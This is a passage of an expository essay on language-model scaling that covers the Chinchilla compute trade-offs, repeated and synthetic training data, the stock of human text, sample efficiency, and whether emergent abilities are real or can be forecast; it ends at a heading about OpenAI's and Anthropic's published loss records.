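Developers also keep models small on purpose. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a network with half Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as much text and about 30% more training compute. But running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller network would need half as much compute to run, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Pope suggests that current models may have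 gone 100 times beyond the Chinchilla balance.

For mixture-of-experts models, the balance between training data and parameters depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, but about 670 per active parameter.

### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, extra parameters have made models less accurate, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find such tasks. Entrants had to show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. One winning task was to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending, presumably because they had memorised it better.

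Most of these declines reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested such models on eleven prize-winning tasks, and on six of them performance fell with size and then recovered. Adding one worked example to the prompt turned the remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. When the examples also included intermediate reasoning, performance on many tasks improved steadily with size.

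Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems, which made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark, and found the pattern within several model families. The researchers selected these problems because they showed the pattern, so some may be due to chance. As the paper's title indicates, requiring short answers can reverse the ranking, in which case the larger models were able to solve the problems but the way they answered led to mistakes. Inverse scaling is an exception to the idea that bigger is better, but it affects a small share of problems and often disappears when the prompt changes.

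### Parameters and synapses

Hinton puts the number of connections, or synapses, in the brain at 100 trillion, about 36 times K3's parameter count. His remark about how much chatbots know is evidence against treating that ratio as a measure of how far models still have to go.

A synapse and a parameter do different jobs. A synapse links two particular neurons, while a language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text. A parameter is a single number, normally fixed once training ends, but the strength of a synapse changes with use, sometimes within a fraction of a second, so one number does not fully describe it. Many of the brain's synapses serve sight, movement and the regulation of the body, functions a text model does not need.

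People also have far more connections for each word they encounter than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 550 million words over 50 years, or one word for every 180,000 synapses. V4.1-Flash was trained on about 80 tokens per parameter. People learn from much more than words, but the difference is so large that an extra connection is unlikely to help a brain and a model equally.

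The best-known forecast to use the brain as a yardstick is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She compared amounts of computation rather than numbers of synapses. One anchor assumed that such a system would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and others used different biological quantities, such as all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra then estimated when developers would be able to afford to train such a system, and arrived at a date around the 2050s.

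Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this date is about twenty years too late. Cotra expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was nearer 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that developers' effective computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200, several times larger than the gap between K3's parameter count and the brain's synapse count. The choice of anchor was not the main problem, since keeping only the most plausible brain-based one would hardly have changed the result.

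## What more data adds, and how much there is

The Chinchilla formula counts every training token as if it came from text the model had never seen. A developer who wants more data can collect more distinct text, run the same text through the network again, or replace poor text with better text. Each option lowers the loss by a different amount and reaches its limit at a different point.

### Training on the same text more than once

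One pass through the training set is an epoch, and most large models of the early 2020s were trained for only one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much further passes help. They trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In the main comparison, they fixed the model's size and the compute, and varied only how much of the text was new. A model trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

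From these runs they fitted a formula for "effective" data, the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. For a training set of 1 trillion distinct tokens, it gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
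| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 16 trillion |

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it never predicts harm from another pass over the data. Real models can overfit, which means they learn details peculiar to the training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, but excluded most such runs when they fitted the formula.

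Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

penalty = P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. Repeated tokens still count towards D, so they continue to shrink the data term, but the penalty grows with every pass and is largest for a big model with little text. This changes the advice to developers. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the plain Chinchilla formula favoured a model with 700 million parameters and 10 passes. A fuller version of the new formula favoured 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. When the researchers trained both, the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4.

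Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by finding how much new text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter.

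Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. On a fixed set of 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When larger models got proportionally more text, the best number barely changed. Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row was far worse than going through the whole set repeatedly. Computer code tolerated less repetition than prose.

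Part of the damage comes from ordinary training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by raising the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. The best value was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

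Kim and colleagues gained still more from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Their ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a loss that the usual method would need 3.75 times as much text to match. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but a single small model trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

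*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows how far to raise weight decay as models grow and make more passes over the data. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe of Lovelace and colleagues stopped improving at about 10^19 operations. The new recipe was still improving at 10^20, where its perplexity was 14% below the earlier recipe's best.

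These experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for the largest models. All of them show that extra compute can make a fixed body of text as useful as one several times larger, but none shows a gain close to a hundredfold.

### Better-chosen text

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of text affects scaling. The team built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 training sets made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 with filters that removed material such as near-duplicates, offensive pages, placeholder text or pages that few other sites link to. For the other nine, a language model rewrote pages as clearer prose, questions and answers or textbook chapters, and some of these sets also included original pages. The team trained over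 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate Chinchilla-type formula to each training set.

All the constants changed, including the exponents, but stricter filtering didn't move the exponents steadily in one direction. One exponent rose when the team removed offensive pages, fell when they removed garbled text, fell again when they removed pages with few links, and rose when they removed duplicates.

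A larger exponent usually came with a larger coefficient, and the two have opposite effects on the loss. Suppose a filter doubles the coefficient B in the data term and raises the exponent b from 0.28 to 0.31. The filter then raises the data term below about 11 billion tokens and lowers it above that. A developer who tried this filter only on small models would reject it, even though it would help a large one. Ardalani and colleagues found that rankings of training sets change with scale, and they recommend comparing fitted curves instead of small trial runs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varied, in some cases by a factor of about a hundred.

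Removing duplicates saved far more compute than the reduction in text would suggest, and mixing rewritten pages with originals worked better than using either alone. Filtering by links alone was no better than not filtering. The ranking of the filters also depended partly on which texts the team used to measure loss, so a training set's quality depends partly on what the model is for. Still, training text can be useful even if it doesn't resemble the test text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested only on ordinary language.

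### How much human text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when developers would use it up. They started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, using figures of about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. The whole index, by their estimate, holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed, then multiplied by two to five because developers can train on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

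The allowance for repetition has held up well. When a repeated token is worth half a new one on average, five passes over a text are worth three times as much as one pass (1 + 4 × 0.5), and ten passes are worth 5.5 times as much.

In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would most likely use up the stock of text in 2028, with an 80% chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032. Training small models on unusually large amounts of text would bring the date forward. In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. They revised the forecast because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as good as books and scientific papers, and because training on the same text more than once had worked.

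At that growth rate, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but the published figures are lower. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, including images, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion for another new model. The 45 trillion tokens are about 15% of the central estimate of the stock, and nearly half of the lowest plausible estimate. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 45 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2029, close to the revised forecast of 2028.

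The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so some may be closer to the limit. Still, public evidence doesn't support the claim that developers have already reached it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes and disputes two well-known versions of this claim. Elon Musk said that all human data for training had been exhausted, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever spoke of "peak data".

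Text runs short much sooner in some fields and languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, one large web collection has only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Developers usually mix such scarce text with plentiful text and repeat only the scarce part. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes this case as little explored. Chai and Xiong found that repeating part of the training set did about a quarter of the harm predicted by their rule for repeating all of it.

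Other sources of text also have limits. Social media platforms and messaging apps may each hold around a quadrillion tokens. According to Villalobos and colleagues, using them would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half and seriously compromise users' privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers could also add parameters without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

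### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The best-known danger of training on such text is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and the text becomes steadily more uniform and less realistic.

Suppose a model generates the training text for its successor, and an obscure fact it knows would appear in that text once on average. The fact has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If the successor trains on nothing else, it cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear first, and each model's mistakes pass to the next.

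The danger depends on each model training only on text generated by the one before it. In the research that Villalobos and colleagues review, keeping human text in the mixture and making the generated text more varied each reduced the damage. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on this text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model did not collapse, and its loss was lower than the first model's. That loss matched the extrapolated limit for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone.

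The generated text added no facts to the 200 million tokens, so the second model must have learned more from the same material. Kim and colleagues suggest that the procedure works like a hidden ensemble of the two models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a related method by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write one document from another on a similar subject, then added its output to the training set. The method achieved up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text.

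Generated text can add something new when there is an independent way to check it. A program can verify a calculation or run a piece of code, and developers can discard whatever fails. Practice tasks with checkable answers are useful training data for the same reason. It is less clear how well this approach works for history or legal advice, where no program can check the answer.

Developers do not fully control how much generated text they train on, because the web now contains so much of it. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated text out of the web pages it used for V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A filter can miss some of it, but models are not learning only from earlier models' output as long as new human writing remains in the training set.

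### Learning more from each example

If text is limited, it matters how much a model learns from each piece, which researchers call sample efficiency. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that recent progress has come mainly from wider and better data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from each example. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words or tokens by adulthood. V4.1-Flash was trained on about 225,000 times as many. The largest training sets Patel considers possible would contain hundreds of trillions of tokens, around a million times what that person takes in.

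Patel gives two more pieces of evidence. First, AI companies pay specialists, hundreds for a single skill, to write examples and marking schemes. Second, open models catch up with closed ones within about four months. Patel argues that this is because a competitor can collect data by querying a model but cannot copy its training methods that way. The second piece of evidence is weaker, because methods also spread through published papers and people changing jobs.

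The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Prior knowledge also explained much of how quickly people learned a simple video game in an experiment by Dubey and colleagues. Players finished it in under 2 minutes, but took over 20 when the researchers disguised familiar things such as ladders and monsters.

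Trained models also learn quickly when they have the right background. A model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use it correctly straight away, with no change to its parameters. On this view, the right comparison for a trained model is an educated adult, and pretraining corresponds to everything that formed that adult, including evolution.

Patel replies that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He also points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs an enormous number of examples to acquire a new skill. Learning within a session doesn't answer this second point, because it doesn't last and the dispute is about what it takes to learn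 something permanently.

Another objection is that a child takes in far more than words. The LessWrong essay estimates that sights, sounds and touch, if counted as tokens, would equal or exceed the largest training sets. Patel's estimate is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The difference depends largely on how one counts a stream of images that changes little from moment to moment. But both Patel and the researcher Steven Byrnes, who commented on the essay, point to people who have been blind from birth. Byrnes thinks vision makes up over 99% of the data that reach the brain, yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, and he says much the same of deafblind people. The volume of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the gap. Another commenter suggested that people's ability to look for information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes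 matters more.

The last major reply is that larger networks need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain has far more connections than any model. Patel answers that, under the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed only about tenfold for a model with the best balance of text and parameters. The corrected constants give about sevenfold. Many current models are far from that balance, so the possible reduction is larger. For the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, the corrected formula gives a reduction of about 260-fold, but a person used about 110,000 times less text than the model.

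This calculation relies on the Chinchilla formula's disputed assumption that the effects of text and size add up. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it used 200 million tokens, about as much language as a child encounters. They estimated that an unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size would lower the loss only to 3.17, while their fits suggest that unlimited text would lower it to about 1.9. Known methods cannot make up for so little data by adding connections, at least in models that learn from text alone.

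Patel accepts that poor sample efficiency may not matter much commercially. A company can spread the cost of training a model once over billions of sessions, so it can afford to supply vast numbers of examples of any common task. Poor sample efficiency is a greater handicap in jobs that regularly produce problems unlike anything in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering as one of those jobs.

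## Whether better prediction brings new abilities

Lower loss supports the case for independent operation only if it brings new abilities. The main reason to expect that it will is that some text can't be predicted well without working out something about what produced it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, built artificial sequences for which this is strictly true. Each sequence records successive states of a row of coloured cells, and a rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With two colours there are eight possible neighbourhoods, and therefore 256 possible rules. When each sequence follows a rule drawn at random from several, the network is given the rows but not the rule, so it can predict the next row well only by inferring the rule from earlier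 rows.

Training may still fail to find a way to do this. A transformer trained on similar sequences with rows of 512 cells made no progress until the researchers steered its attention to the relevant cells. It then learned the task immediately.

Some ordinary text, such as worked mathematics and computer code, is a bit like these sequences. But average loss can also fall because of improvements that don't matter to any task. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic well enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.99. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023. If one token in ten is a punctuation mark, raising the probability of the right mark by 1% lowers the average about four times as much.

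Performance on a task depends on the model's loss on the right answer, given the question. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this loss can differ from the average loss, because documents differ in loss and a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. Researchers have to measure whether the two losses fall together.

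### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The best-known evidence came from comparing models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and listed dozens of cases. On a test of short sums, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest did far better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only at around 100 billion parameters.

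If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict them by extending the trend from smaller models, and a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

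p^10 = e^(−10 × loss per digit)

A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer therefore turns a steady improvement into a jump:

| Probability per digit | Loss per digit | Wrong digits in ten, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of wrong digits from five to two but raises the score by only 11 percentage points. Raising the accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the average from two to 0.5 and raises the score by 49 points. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions and appear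 to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting the wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved one of two harsh measures, which required either an exact match with the correct text or the highest probability on the correct option. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

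Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in models that still scored at chance. They doubted that the scoring explained everything, because jumps also occurred on tasks that only required choosing a category.

Both papers are now dated, since they discuss models from 2020 to 2022, when three-digit addition was still difficult. The reply still matters for interpreting benchmarks, but it does not make all-or-nothing scoring wrong, because someone who needs a ten-digit account number cannot use one with only nine correct digits. Gradual underlying progress can therefore produce a sudden change in what a model can be used for. The same arithmetic applies to errors that accumulate over long tasks.

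### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two versions, in different languages, of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. That figure applies to the mixture of text they used, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Although this measure is gradual, it too stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2.

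Part of this jump may have little to do with knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMLU scores jump when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The researchers reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model, then retrained it 80 times from different random starting values on the same mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, the runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not produce valid answers, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times the size learned the format in every run.

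The same team found a split of this kind in models trained to do addition. They trained hundreds of tiny transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs could handle the longer sums and others largely failed, although runs of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples. To rule out a scoring effect, the researchers used the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which has no threshold, and still found the two groups.

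The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, except that the successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. So there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Researchers who train only one network of each size see a jump at whatever size their run happens to succeed, and may mistake that size for the minimum. Developers of the largest models are in this position because they can hardly afford to train one eighty times.

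Baherwani and colleagues studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They used Pythia, the family of open models that Michaud and colleagues had also studied. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each size from 160 million parameters up, all ten models learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In any one run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model.

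At the same moment, several attention heads changed. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and it determines which earlier tokens the network draws on. These heads had spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence, but now some focused on the previous token and others on the number to copy. The researchers then took the version saved just before the jump and forced 16 of its heads to use the later attention patterns. This change alone gave the earlier version most of the ability.

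*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer with fewer than a certain number of layers cannot solve at a given difficulty. This limit holds however the answers are scored.

In all of these cases, the network needs a particular internal mechanism, and half of that mechanism is almost useless. This agrees with Michaud and colleagues' theory that a network has separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. However, the clearest examples come from very small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show how many of large models' abilities arise this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who take a third position and attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

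### Equal loss on the same text

Within one body of training text, loss largely determines when an ability appears. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained on a lot of text performed like a large one trained on less, provided their losses were equal. The same held for 28 smaller models trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. This also explains why ability thresholds stated as parameter counts did not last. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, after training on more and better-filtered text.

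Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what can break the relationship. They compared over 6,000 saved versions of models, changing one ingredient at a time, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. The results fitted the formula

task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^k + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on ordinary text and on the task, and K and k are fitted constants. Changing the number or width of layers had almost no effect on this curve. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, moved it only slightly. Changing the training text moved it a great deal, and merely removing duplicates from one collection was enough to produce a small shift.

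*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same abilities. The researchers checked this on two versions of the transformer that place a stabilising step at different points in each layer. Models of both kinds, with 4 to 134 million parameters, fell on the same line when accuracy was plotted against loss. This lets an engineer compare two designs without knowing what abilities a given loss brings, because the design that reaches that loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute. The researchers warn that this shortcut fails when the training data change.

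Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) give the clearest example of that failure in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained one series of models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, and another on C4, a collection of web pages. The C4 models improved steadily on eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, but remained at chance in mathematics and programming, even with the largest compute budgets in that series. Their loss fell as scaling laws predict, but C4 contained too little mathematics and code for the lower loss to help with either.

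As with Ardalani and colleagues' filters, a comparison between training sets depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, an earlier paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. On a test of questions about a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training set at a given loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on code instead, C4 looked better.

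So the second step of the argument depends on what the training text contains. Lower loss brings the kinds of abilities that the text exercises, and simply adding more data doesn't guarantee any particular ability.

### Forecasting an average or a named task

Developers want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay for it. Average performance across tasks is the easiest thing to forecast. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, at several model sizes, and plotted mean accuracy on five language tasks against loss. All the models fell on one curve. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in a mean, which also makes it useful for tracking general progress.

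Performance on individual tasks is less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. These classifications can depend on details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reversed direction in one research group's results but followed a clean curve in those of another group, which used a different number of answer options. Performance on a yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one set of models, but only because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

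Krajewski and colleagues got much better results by leaving out loss and predicting accuracy directly from training compute. Their formula is

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^k

where C is the compute, and A and k are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. (For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.) Suppose the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A model that starts at 5% then goes to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The scoring reply leads to a formula of the same shape. If an answer takes several tokens and the loss on each falls as a power law, the negative logarithm of accuracy does so too. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their own formula works.

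The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, it predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks to within about 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss gave errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first stage carried over into the second.

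This conflicts less with the 39% figure than it appears to, because Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, a single training recipe and a fixed mixture of data, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Under those conditions, a developer can forecast the score on a specific benchmark reasonably well for models a few times larger in scale than those used to fit the formula.

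A forecast can also use a model's early results. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a model's scores on 66 tasks from the model's accuracy during the first fifth of its training, together with its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. Versions of the network that received only the average loss did worse, so averaging discards information about abilities.

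These forecasts are all for models straight after pretraining, but most people use models that have been trained further, and developers do this in many different ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore used results from over 7,000 models to estimate what score is attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that about 98% of models score below. The table gives each curve's value at 10^24 operations, enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens.

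| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | mostly |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 56% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | difficult competition mathematics | 54% | no |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes |

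Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curves held over time by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The researchers estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the mathematics test rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, presumably in part because developers trained later models of that size on far more text.

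A forecast based on compute can stay accurate for years in one subject and become useless in another. Before further training, models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, so better methods of further training had much more room to raise scores in those two areas. The attainable score also rose much more consistently with compute than scores before further training did. Without that training, some models did worse than others that had used less compute.

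### Forecasting which ability comes next

Every method so far requires someone to choose a task first, and most require models that can already do it a little. Researchers can extend these methods to weaker models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect, so researchers can find a trend in small models whose scores still look like zero. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which extra training on a task brought out abilities that smaller models had but did not show. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise found that the loss on a hard science test followed their formula in models whose accuracy never rose above chance.

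These methods could give early warning of an ability that someone has thought to test for, such as writing a working computer virus. They help less when an ability depends on a mechanism that a network either has or lacks, because small models may show no trace of it. They also cannot identify abilities that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that nobody could have told in advance which abilities a given loss would bring. Because loss corresponds to ability, a second model trained on the same text will have much the same skills as the first, but this does not help predict the first model's skills.

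Specialists have also misjudged how a larger model would do on an existing test. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of recognizing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers suspected the failure came from the model's design or from its training only to predict the next token, and proposed a network that reads in both directions. Google's later PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, beat chance on the test without any such change.

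## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of prediction error show

Most experiments on loss and ability used models far smaller than the ones people now use, because the companies with the strongest models had kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its losses going back to GPT-3.5, along with Pachocki's argument that they track the main source of progress in AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December with the losses of Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both men were mainly discussing how to slow AI development, but their figures are the best available test of whether lower loss brings new abilities in the strongest models.

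### What OpenAI measured

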